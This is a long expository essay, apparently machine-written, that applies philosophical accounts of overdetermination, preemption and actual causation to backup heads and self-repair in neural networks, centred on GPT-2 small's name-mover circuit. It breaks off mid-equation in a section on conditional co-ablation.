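# Overdetermination, Preemption and Actual Causation Applied to Redundant Mechanisms in Neural Networks

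## Why removing a cause can leave its effect in place

In redundant causation, several events occur, each of which would have brought about the same effect without the others. It has two main forms. In overdetermination, the events are equally good candidates for the cause, as when two rocks strike a bottle at the same instant and either alone would have broken it. In preemption, one event brings about the effect and cuts off the other, which philosophers call the backup, as when a gunman holds his fire because his partner has already shot. The most natural test for a cause, the but-for test, counts one event as a cause of another if the other would not have happened without it. This test fails in both forms because the effect would still happen if either event were removed, just as the bottle would still break without one of the rocks.

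Philosophers did not have computers in mind when they collected these examples and developed definitions to handle them. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output, have since encountered the same structure. They have switched off a part of a network that clearly performs a function and found that the network still performs it.

The best-studied instance is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Three of its internal parts, attention heads that researchers call name movers, copy that name to the output. Researchers usually measure success by the logit margin, here the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing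 all three name movers lowered the average margin over many such sentences only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. By the but-for test, then, the name movers do not cause the model to write "Mary" on a typical prompt, even though they copy the name to the output in the intact model.

### How a transformer arrives at a word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each position a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Twelve layers then revise these vectors in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for that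 position and every earlier one, then brings in information mostly from the positions with high weights.

No layer overwrites the work of the one before. Every head and every MLP reads the current vector at a position and adds its own output to it. The vector is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

final stream = token embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

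The embedding is the vector that the position starts with. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit, so a margin of 2.57 means that the model gives "Mary" about 13 times the probability of "John", and a margin of 2.29 means about 10 times.

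As long as the rescaling factor stays the same, each component's output adds a definite amount to each logit, called the component's direct effect. A component can also help indirectly, by writing something into the residual stream that later components use. Ablation measures both effects together, because the researcher replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input and then lets the rest of the network run. If the later components' outputs stayed the same, ablating a head would remove exactly its direct effect from the logits. But later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream, and the resulting changes can offset the loss.

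### The name-mover circuit and its backups

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified the name movers while trying to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small in terms of its heads. In this behaviour, called indirect object identification, the model predicts which of two names in a sentence is not the subject of the last clause. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean margin of 3.56.

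Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what the head sent directly to the logits with what it had produced on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. This reduced the margin most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and head, counted from zero). They then looked for the heads that those three depended on, repeated the procedure further back, and ended with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name, John, has occurred twice. Others, which they named S-inhibition heads, carry this information to the last position, where it steers the name movers' attention away from John. The name movers attend to Mary instead, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy whatever they attend to. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that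 these "negative" name movers hedge the prediction, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the backups while checking for anything their search had missed. They knocked out all the name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages, and the margin fell by only 5%. (Gong and colleagues, using their own prompts and procedure, found a drop of 11%, which is also small.) A second search, run on the damaged network, found heads that now wrote the name directly to the output, and Wang and colleagues labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the undamaged network, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique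 that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness to missing parts.

### Compensation in other models

Dropout is not necessary for this behaviour. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers. Often a later attention layer increased its contribution. Some late MLPs that normally push down the token the model favours also pushed it down less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

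The same paper distinguishes these two mechanisms with a small equation. An earlier component contributes x to the output, and a later component adds an amount f that depends on x. Under erasure, f is always −x, so the earlier component has no net effect and the total is zero whether or not it is present. Under repair, f is zero while the earlier component works normally, so the earlier component supplies the entire output. When it does not work normally, the later component supplies the missing amount, and the total stays at its normal value. Removing the earlier component therefore leaves the total unchanged in both cases.

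Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text across several model families, where earlier work had used whole layers and special prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such repair widely, but it was partial and very uneven. The network might restore almost none of a head's effect on one token and more than all of it on the next. They roughly estimated that layer normalisation alone might account for 30% of the repair. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. It is hard to call this rescaling a backup. They also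 noticed that the backup name movers move names in other texts while the regular ones are intact, so a head is a backup only relative to some task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components oppose the primary one even in the undamaged model, so ablation releases an effect that was already present. In the name-mover circuit, this account fitted seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's effects even in normal runs in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

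It is still unclear what to call a cause in these cases. Rushing and Nanda asked whether a component is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for" when it has a large direct effect but the network fully repairs the damage from ablating it. McGrath and colleagues asked whether the layer that acts in the intact network is responsible for an output, or the circuits that compensate after ablation. They suggested that the philosophical literature on actual causation might help, and Aaron Mueller has since applied that literature directly to neural networks.

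### Lewis's definition of a cause

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general causal claim, while "her smoking caused her cancer" is a claim about actual causation, meaning that one particular event caused another. Interpretability research makes both kinds of claim. "Head 9.9 moves names" is a general claim, and an average margin over many prompts is evidence for it. "Head 9.9's output caused the model to write 'Mary' on this prompt" is a claim about actual causation, and an average is only weak evidence about it. An average drop of 0.28 in the margin is compatible with ablation changing the answer on quite a few prompts, or on none.

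Counterfactual theories are accounts of what makes an actual-cause claim true. The idea goes back to David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause as an object followed by another where, "if the first object had not been ...". Hume did not distinguish this from a different definition based on regular succession, and the regularity definition dominated philosophy for two centuries. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis revived the counterfactual definition and made it precise in *Causation*.

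The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the three steps of his theory in full. The theory starts with two distinct events, c and e, that both occurred.

- Event e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred had c not occurred.
- A causal chain is a finite sequence of actual events in which each event after the first causally depends on the one before it.
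- Event c is a cause of e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e.

Requiring a cause to be distinct from its effect rules out trivial cases. If you had not written "rr", you would not have written "Larry", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry" and does not cause it.

To judge what would have happened without c, Lewis considers the possible world lacking c that differs least from the actual one. That world has the same past until just before c, when a small local change removes c, and events then follow the usual laws. Lewis rules out backtracking, which means inferring from c's absence that c's own causes must have been absent too. An ablation has the same structure. The earlier layers run as they did, the researcher directly changes one output, and the later layers compute from there.

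### Preemption and overdetermination

Lewis needs his second and third steps for cases like this one. Two assassins, A and B, aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A shoot, holds back. A's shot caused the death, but the death does not depend on it, because B would have killed the dictator if A had not fired.

A chain of two dependences connects A to the death through A's bullet in mid-flight. The bullet depends on A's taking aim, because it would not have been in the air otherwise. The death depends on the bullet, because B has already held back by the time the bullet is halfway to its target, and if it vanished there the dictator would live. This argument fails if we backtrack and reason that with no bullet in the air A must not have fired, so B would have. No chain leads from B to the death, so A is a cause and B is not, which is the right result.

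This is early preemption: the main process shuts down the backup before the effect occurs. Collins, Hall and Paul diagram it in *Counterfactuals and Causation* with idealised on-off neurons. One neuron fires and sets off the effect through an intermediate neuron. It also inhibits another neuron, through which a rival signal would have produced the same effect. In a neural network, a head that stays inactive because it reads the primary head's output in the residual stream would be in the position of B, who sees that A has fired.

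In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the empty space a moment later. This is late preemption, because nothing prevents Billy's rock from breaking the bottle until Suzy's has broken it. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but the shattering does not depend on her throw. Nor does it depend on any stage of her rock's flight, since Billy's rock is already on its way and would break the bottle if hers were removed. Every candidate chain of dependence from her throw to the shattering therefore fails at its last link, and Lewis's 1973 theory wrongly implies that her throw was not a cause.

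In the final case, the two rocks land at exactly the same moment. Neither throw preempts the other, and the shattering does not depend on either throw or on either rock in flight. On the theory, then, neither throw is a cause, even though the bottle would not have shattered if neither rock had been thrown. Lewis did not consider this a serious problem, because he thought that we have no clear judgements about cases of symmetrical overdetermination and that they are therefore poor tests of a theory.

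Researchers who study neural networks can't easily set aside cases of redundant causes. Wang and colleagues gave a toy example in which two identical circuits run in parallel and the model answers correctly if either of them does. They wanted an explanation to include both circuits because the model uses both. They doubted that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, but thought redundancy was more likely within the narrow part of a model's behavior that a researcher usually examines.

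### Two later attempts by Lewis

Without Suzy's throw, Billy's would have broken the bottle slightly later and in a slightly different way. The shattering that occurred would therefore depend on Suzy's throw if events were so fragile that any change of time or manner made a different event. Lewis rejected this view of events. Suppose a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, and the victim eats pudding before drinking it. Without the pudding, that exact death would not have occurred, so the view would wrongly count the pudding as a cause of the death.

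Anyone who ablates a head faces the same choice about how to define the effect. If the effect is that the model scores "Mary" above "John", then judging by the average figures, removing the name movers usually leaves it in place. Removing them does change the effect if it is defined as a margin of exactly 2.57, but so does removing almost any head in the model.

In 1986 Lewis took a different approach. If Billy were absent and Suzy threw exactly as before, the shattering would depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the bottle is intrinsically the same in both cases. Lewis proposed that the shattering in the original case *quasi-depends* on the throw, because the process matches one, in a world with the same laws, in which the dependence is real. A causal chain may then contain links of dependence or quasi-dependence. The analogous experiment on GPT-2 small would be to silence the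 backups and see whether the answer then depends on the name movers.

Quasi-dependence can give the wrong answer when no causal process is cut off. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Since soldiers obey the higher rank, they advance because of the major. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who discovered cases of this sort, calls them trumping. The process from the sergeant's shout to the soldiers' advance still runs to completion, and it matches a process in which the sergeant shouts alone and the soldiers obey him. The advance therefore quasi-depends on the sergeant's order, even though the soldiers didn't advance because of it.

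In *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, John Collins gives a further reason why Lewis dropped the idea. Some events cause an effect by preventing something that would have prevented it. The S-inhibition heads look like an example, since they keep the name movers from copying "John", and copying it would have kept "Mary" from winning. An effect depends on such an event only if there was a threat to prevent, and the threat lies outside the process. Two processes can therefore match perfectly even though the effect depends on the event in only one of them, so a match guarantees less than Lewis needed.

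In his last theory, *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) changed what counts as dependence. He asked not only whether e would have occurred without c, but also whether slightly different versions of c, which he called alterations, would have changed whether, when or how e occurred. If e varies across a substantial range of alterations, c influences e, and c causes e if a chain of influence connects them. If Suzy had thrown a little sooner or used a lighter rock, the shattering would have changed accordingly, whereas similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference to it. The major's order also counts as a cause, because if he had shouted something else, the soldiers would have done something else, whatever the sergeant shouted.

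The main objection is that far too many things count as influences. Rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the fire burns, but we would ordinarily call it a cause of the delay, not of the fire. The pudding again counts as a cause, since it influences the manner of the death. Influence also misses some causes. Collins describes a wizard, Merlin, who turns a prince into a frog and thereby trumps a rival's later spell. If Merlin knows only one spell and can cast it only at noon, there are no alterations of it to consider, yet it still causes the transformation. Collins and colleagues add a version of late preemption in which the signal that arrives first also slows the other one, just enough that the slower signal would have arrived at the same moment had the first been absent, so not even the timing of the effect depends on its cause.

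The objection about easy influence is, if anything, stronger for a transformer. The residual stream is a sum, so a small change to almost any head's output moves the margin a little. Head 10.7 pushes "Mary" down, but it influences the margin as surely as head 9.9 does. A definition that counted both as causes of the answer "Mary" could not distinguish them, but the 1973 definition risks leaving out 9.9 altogether.

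The but-for test misses causes, and the obvious ways of loosening it either fail on some cases or count nearly everything as a cause. This leaves open which components of a network count as causes when the output would have been the same without them.

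## Writing the network as a causal model

Before deciding which components caused an answer, a researcher has to decide which components are candidates, what to compare each one with, and what counts as the effect. Philosophers who study actual causation usually make these decisions explicit in a causal model. The model consists of variables and structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. A few variables receive their values from outside the model. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the equations have exactly one solution, which describes what actually happened. To work out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, we replace its equation with that value, leave the other equations alone and solve again.

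A trained transformer already has the form of a causal model. Its code computes every activation from earlier ones, so running a prompt solves the model's equations, and ablating a head replaces one of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers have access to these networks that a neuroscientist could only imagine having to a brain. But many causal models fit the same computation, and the causes we identify can depend on which model we use.

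### Which components are variables

A variable can stand for a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a set of heads. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, write that the choice of variables "essentially determines the 'language' of the discussion". If a model of a forest fire has no variable for unattended campfires, nobody can use it to show that one caused the fire. Likewise, a model with one variable per attention layer cannot express the claim that head 9.9 caused anything.

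The choice of variables can make redundancy appear or disappear. Suppose that two heads each write "Mary" strongly enough to make it the answer without the other. If each head has its own variable, the answer has no but-for dependence on either one. It does depend on the pair if both heads are represented by a single variable whose alternative value is "both silent". A causal claim therefore needs a stated unit, as Mueller (2024) also advises in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

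A variable can also be a direction across many neurons, rather than a component defined by the architecture. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so that two matching pairs count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Earlier work that treated sets of neurons as the variables failed to find this algorithm. Rotating a layer's activation space, so that each variable became a direction across many neurons, revealed it. But the choice of variables needs limits, because Geiger and colleagues report a recent theorem showing that if any one-to-one recoding of the activations is allowed, almost every network implements every algorithm.

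Several explanations can fit even when researchers have less freedom in choosing them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed, and found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour. It recommends that researchers state the practical goal of an explanation, because the network's behaviour alone may not identify a single explanation.

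### What to compare a component with

To ask whether a head's output caused an answer, we have to specify what the head would have produced instead. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the margin for "Mary" on one prompt and 1.8 on an average prompt. If the outputs of later components stay the same, replacing the head's output with zero lowers the margin by 2.0, while replacing it with the average lowers the margin by only 0.2. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the head's whole contribution mattered, while mean ablation tests whether the difference between that contribution and its average mattered.

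Mueller notes that researchers generally regard zero as an unprincipled contrast value unless a unit's normal resting value is zero. An average can be just as artificial. In an example Mueller takes from Neel Nanda, the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the circle's centre, which no input ever produces. Copying the activation from a run on another input avoids this problem for a single component, because the component really takes that value. But if a researcher copies values into several components from different inputs, the combination may still never occur on any input.

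Philosophers have a similar worry about remote possibilities. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) discusses a terrorist who is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand. He presses it with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite did not cause the explosion, which would have happened without it. But suppose we add a third possibility to the model, that the dog mauls him so badly that he can't press anything. Now the explosion depends on what the dog did, and we might say that the bomb went off because the dog merely bit him. Hitchcock allows this model only if we take the mauling seriously as a possibility. Similarly, an extreme enough value in almost any component of a network will ruin its answer, but this is poor evidence that the component's actual value caused the original answer.

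### The margin or the token

The effect can be graded, such as the logit margin, or discrete, such as the token that the model chooses. Suppose that three heads, a, b and c, each add 1 to the margin for "Mary" over "John", while everything else in the network favours "John" by 1.5:

M = a + b + c − 1.5

With all three heads at 1, the margin M is 1.5 and the network outputs "Mary". Setting any one head to 0 lowers M to 0.5, so the margin depends on every head. The output is still "Mary" at 0.5, though, so the choice of token doesn't depend on any single head. The output changes to "John" only if at least two heads are set to 0.

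This assumes that the model always outputs its highest-scoring token. If it samples instead, removing one head lowers the probability of "Mary" from about 82% to 62%, counting only the two names. Each head then affects the probability of the answer, and it may be impossible to say whether the model would have output "Mary" without that head. Hitchcock's account assumes determinism and sets such cases aside.

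The effect in a causal model can be an activation inside the network instead of the output. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit included a layer 3 feature (a pattern of activation that researchers extract and treat as a unit) that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, because the search had kept only parts that affected the final prediction. When Mueller took the feature's activation as the effect, the search found the missing earlier steps. Features in layer 0 responded to particular numbers, those in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and those in layer 2 to increasing sequences.

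### Four small models

Four structures are enough to show why an output can persist after a component is removed. Below, 1 means that something happens and 0 means that it does not, except in the two models that use graded quantities. Removing a component sets it to 0.

| Model | Equations | Actual values | After one removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | Y = A or B | A = 1, B = 1, Y = 1 | Without A or without B, Y = 1 |
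| Triggered backup | B = R and not P; Y = P or B | P = 1, R = 1, B = 0, Y = 1 | Without P, B = 1 and Y = 1 |
| Cancelling paths | r = 1 − 2.7c; L = 3c + r | c = 1, r = −1.7, L = 1.3 | Without c, r = 1.0 and L = 1.0 |
| Additive margin with a threshold | M = a + b + c − 1.5; Y = 1 if M > 0 | a = b = c = 1, M = 1.5, Y = 1 | Without any one head, M = 0.5 and Y = 1 |

The either-or model has the same structure as two rocks hitting a bottle together. In the triggered-backup model, P stands for the primary head writing the answer, B for the backup head writing it, and R for the backup being ready, meaning earlier layers have supplied everything it needs. The backup writes the answer only if it is ready and the primary head does not write it. Apart from R, these are the equations Hitchcock gives for a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve.

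In the cancelling-paths model, L is the margin, c is a component, and r is the contribution of later components that read c's output. The component adds 3 to L directly but lowers r by 2.7, so removing it lowers L by only 0.3. Unlike the backup head, which contributes nothing in the normal run, the later components reduce the margin whenever c is present. Ahmad and colleagues described compensation in the name-mover circuit in much this way.

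Real heads output vectors, so the two binary models are idealisations. "P = 1" has to mean something like "the primary head adds enough to the margin for the right name to score highest".

### What makes a model apt

Philosophers call a model apt if it represents a situation well enough for us to identify causes from it. Hitchcock gives three requirements. The equations must not imply false counterfactuals, they must not represent dependence between events that are not distinct, and the variables should leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously.

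A researcher can test the equations against a network by making the intervention and running the model, which is an advantage over cases about assassins. But McDonald (2022) argues in *Apt Causal Models and The Relativity of Actual Causation* that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities, so the researcher still has to choose which interventions the equations should predict correctly. An equation for a backup head might hold when the primary head's output is replaced with its output on another ordinary sentence, but fail when that output is set to zero.

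The variables in a causal model should also be distinct from one another. The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, so a model should not treat the layer's output as a separate event that head 9.9 causes. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* gives a subtler example, in which a lever sends a train down one of two tracks that lead to the same station. If there can only be one train, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" are alternatives and belong to a single variable. If each track gets its own variable, we can hold the unused track empty while switching the lever, and the train never arrives. The lever then counts as a cause of the arrival, although the train would have arrived either way. A head's attention weights always add up to one, so a separate variable for each weight would likewise allow combinations that the head cannot produce.

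Leaving a variable out can do as much damage. In the triggered-backup model, suppose that we drop B and write Y directly in terms of P and R. Substituting the equation for B gives

Y = P or (R and not P) = P or R

The shorter model is the either-or model with different variable names. It gives the correct value of Y for every combination of P and R. But the primary head and the backup's readiness have identical roles in it, so a case of preemption now looks like overdetermination. No definition of cause that uses only the equations and values can distinguish the two, because the model leaves out the difference between them.

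Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, makes the same point with Suzy and Billy. If the only variables are the two throws and the shattering, the bottle shatters if either child throws, and their roles are symmetrical. Halpern therefore adds variables for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits it only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit it, which is the equation for B again. In the actual case this variable is 0, which distinguishes Billy from Suzy.

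Two proposals about which variables a model must include would rule out the shortened model. B lies between P and Y, but P also affects Y directly, so B only partly mediates P's effect. According to McDonald, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that we may drop a variable that carries all of an effect, but not one that carries only part of it. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* defends a new principle of aptness, which she describes elsewhere as requiring a model to include every partial mediator of this kind. Taken strictly, her principle would be very demanding in a transformer, where earlier heads affect nearly every later one.

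Halpern proves that adding variables to a causal model can switch a verdict between "cause" and "not a cause" without end, even if each addition preserves every relation among the old variables. The construction adds variables that make a difference only when they take abnormal values. If we rule out such values, a single event that is not a cause will not become one as we add variables. This restriction seems reasonable for everyday examples such as rocks thrown at a bottle, but an ablation may well set a network component to a value it never normally takes. A stable verdict about a network therefore depends partly on choosing sensible contrast values.

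Halpern adds that including a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it. We can easily intervene on heads and neurons, but we can intervene on a variable such as "the name-moving mechanism is active" only after specifying which activations would turn it on or off. Halpern concludes that building a good model is still more of an art than a science, but McDonald thinks it is too early to give up on a systematic account.

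### Separate routes to the same effect

In the cancelling-paths model, c helps the answer by one route and hinders it by another. Lewis's theory uses only what would happen if a single event were absent, so it captures only the small net effect. Hitchcock proposes testing one route at a time. A route is a chain of variables in which each one appears in the equation for the next. To test it, we hold every variable on the other routes at its actual value, change the candidate cause, and see whether the effect changes. If it does, the route is active. For Hitchcock, one event causes another if an active route connects them in an apt model.

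The direct route from c to L is active. In the normal run, r is −1.7 and L is 1.3. If we remove c and let r respond, L falls only to 1.0, but if we hold r at −1.7, L = 0 − 1.7 = −1.7. The direct effect of c is therefore 3.0, ten times its net effect of 0.3. The model still chooses the right token if we remove c alone, but not if we also hold r fixed. By the same test, the direct route from the primary head to the answer in the triggered-backup model is active, because removing P with B held at 0 gives Y = 0.

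The route through r is harder to isolate because the other route goes straight from c to L, with no variable on it to freeze. Removing c gives the net change of 0.3 again, which has the wrong sign for a route that lowers the margin. Hitchcock discusses a similar case in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who survives because he sees it and ducks. The boulder made him duck, but we would not say that it saved his life. Its fall also created the danger, and we can't hold the danger fixed while imagining that the boulder never fell.

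We could add a variable for the boulder's presence a metre from the hiker's head and hold it fixed. We would then have to imagine a boulder that appears there without having fallen, which Hitchcock considers too far-fetched for an apt model. In a transformer, the equivalent step is routine. Wang and colleagues changed only what a head sent directly to the logits, and changing only what later heads read is just as easy. If d is the copy of c's output that reaches the logits, then L = 3d + r. Holding d at 1 and removing c only from what the later components read gives r = 1 and L = 4.0, so the route through r lowers the margin by 2.7. No ordinary input would put the network in this state, which gives researchers grounds for refusing the test if they insist on realistic possibilities, but not if they only want to know what each connection contributes.

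Hitchcock accepts that causal judgements sometimes concern the effect along a single route and sometimes the net effect across all routes. So "c raises the margin by 3.0" and "c raises the margin by 0.3" can both be true of this network, as long as each claim specifies which effect it describes.

In the boulder example, survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder. Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks will usually not carry along chains either, unless all the information passes through a bottleneck such as the whole residual stream. If so, the output may not depend on one head even if a circuit has an arrow from that head to a second head and another from the second head to the output. Lewis's definition would still count the first head as a cause.

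Freezing other components at their actual values does not make Y depend on A in the either-or model. If B stays at 1, Y is 1 with or without A. Hitchcock offers a weaker test that lets us change B to 0 first, because that change leaves Y at 1. Y then depends on A. He admits that this version is less intuitive and less well motivated.

### Mueller on redundant causes

Mueller's main criticism is that interpretability researchers rely on counterfactual theories of causation without accounting for their known failures, so a search that changes one component at a time can miss a whole set of redundant causes.

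Mueller imagines two neurons that both excite a third unit whose response levels off. Suppose, for example, that the unit's activation is a logistic function of its input, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and that its input is 9 with both neurons active, 3 with one and −3 with neither. Removing either neuron lowers the activation only from about 0.9999 to 0.95, but removing both lowers it to about 0.05. A search that tests neurons one at a time would probably discard both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also warns against reading too much into unchanged behaviour.

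Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, because the primary component, while active, cancels the backup's effect on the output. He claims that ordinary ablation would find the primary, and would find the backup only after the primary was gone. The second claim is right, but the first fails if compensation is complete. In the triggered-backup model, removing P switches B on, so Y stays at 1, and removing B alone changes nothing because B is already 0. Single ablations therefore find neither. Mueller's own example implies the same, since he says that stopping Suzy's throw would not save the bottle.

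When backups compensate only partly, ablation identifies the primary only if the remaining loss meets the researcher's cut-off. Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name movers together reduced the margin by only 0.28, so a cut-off of 0.3 would have excluded them even as a group. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only each head's direct route to the logits, which kept the backups from compensating.

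Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large network, so Mueller's suggested remedies include searches that build up sets step by step and toy networks with known redundancy for developing better methods. An exhaustive search is feasible for a small enough group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models to see whether separate parts of a group can each perform the group's function.

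He also recommends activating components that are normally silent and keeping any that produce the behaviour. This would find both heads in the triggered-backup model, which is useful for listing everything that can produce the answer. But the test shows only that a head can write "Mary", not that it did so on this prompt, so it would also include the backup in the explanation of an answer to which it contributed nothing.

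Mueller argues that these puzzles do not require all-or-nothing causation, so they still arise in neural networks, where effects come in degrees. A neuron can strongly influence a second one, which strongly influences the output, while the first has almost no influence on the output. Components with similar effects can still hide one another's effects. Researchers also usually apply a cut-off to their graded measurements to decide which components to include in a circuit, which makes the result all-or-nothing again. This argument works well for saturating units and backups, but less well for a plain sum, where every component has a measurable effect.

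Mueller concedes this in his discussion of limitations. When he wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were already examples of preemption. He expected that the effects of several causes would usually add up, so each would make a measurable difference that a researcher could discover. But in the additive model, a component can measurably change the margin without changing the token, so additivity makes components easier to find but doesn't settle which of them caused the answer.

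Mueller nevertheless concludes that counterfactual theories are sufficient if we interpret them correctly. He considers several alternatives, including theories that define a cause by what reliably follows from it. He grants that recent versions of these theories explicitly address overdetermination, but doubts that researchers could get evidence for them beyond strong correlation. That doubt seems misplaced for a neural network, in which a researcher can hold some components at their actual values, vary the rest and see whether the answer changes. His better argument is that many rivals to counterfactual theories are appealing because it is hard to find out what would have happened otherwise. In a network, we can run the alternative. Yet in the triggered-backup model, the answer stays the same without the primary head but changes if the backup is also kept inactive, so we still need a theory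 of causation to decide which run matters.

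## Finding out which kind of redundancy is present

When an answer stays the same after a component is removed, any of the four small models could describe what happened. Five experiments help tell them apart, and the table lists them in roughly the order a researcher would run them. The experiment in the fourth row uses a prompt that switches off A and B, P and R, c, or all three additive heads.

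| Experiment | Either-or | Triggered backup | Cancelling paths | Additive margin with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | Y stays at 1 | Y stays at 1 | L falls by 0.3 without c, rises by 1.7 without r | M falls by 1; Y stays at 1 |
| Remove two together | Y = 0 | Y = 0 without P and B | L falls by 1.3 | M falls by 2; Y = 0 |
| Remove another once the primary has gone | Removing B changes Y to 0 | Removing B changes Y to 0 | Removing r lowers L by 1.0 | M falls by 1 again; Y = 0 |
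| Restore one normal value in a failing run | A or B gives Y = 1 | P gives Y = 1, B does not | c raises L by 0.3, r lowers it by 2.7 | M rises by 1; Y stays at 0 |
| Weaken one by degrees | The other does not change | B stays at 0, then switches to 1 | r rises in a straight line | The others do not change |

### Removing one component, then several

We learn more from a single ablation if we record the margin as well as the token, because only the margin changes in the additive model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that an all-or-nothing measure can make important contributors look irrelevant, or make whichever one crosses the threshold look solely responsible.

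The direction of the change also matters, because only the cancelling-paths model contains a component, r, whose removal raises the margin. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small are real examples of such components. Heimersheim and Nanda call them an unsolved problem for circuit analysis, because an explanation that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to account for the model's full performance.

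A component whose removal changes nothing may be redundant or irrelevant. Removing several components together can show which. If their contributions add up, the joint drop in the margin should equal the sum of the separate drops. A larger joint drop suggests that the components were compensating for one another. Gong and colleagues made this comparison in the name-mover circuit, where the intact margin was 2.57.

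| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

For random sets of heads of the same size, the two figures were about equal, so each group largely makes up for the loss of the other. Removing the backups also impairs the intact model about as much as removing the name movers, so these ablations would not show which group normally contributes most. The difference is clear from their direct contributions to the margin, which are 2.52 for the name movers and 0.57 for the backups.

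If removing two components together lowers the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects, that rules out simple addition, but it fits the other three models equally well. In the cancelling-paths model, the separate effects of removing c and r add up to a rise of 1.4, yet removing both lowers the margin by 1.3. It is also hard to know which groups to try, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

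### Removing other components once the primary has gone

Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from primary heads that the researcher already knows about. Their method, conditional co-ablation, removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without its primary heads. Its score for a candidate u is

score(u) = size of u's effect without the primaries − size of u's effect in the intact model

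The effect of removing u is the resulting change in all the logits. We measure its size as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities and averaged over prompts. We use variance because it ignores any amount added equally to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities. A head whose removal has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is. With three name movers as the primary set and 141 candidates, the method takes 283 passes over the prompts in addition to the normal run.

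They also prove that the second condition is necessary in some cases. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, and let a be the activation of a backup, b, which is normally 1. The logits are

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)a] × w

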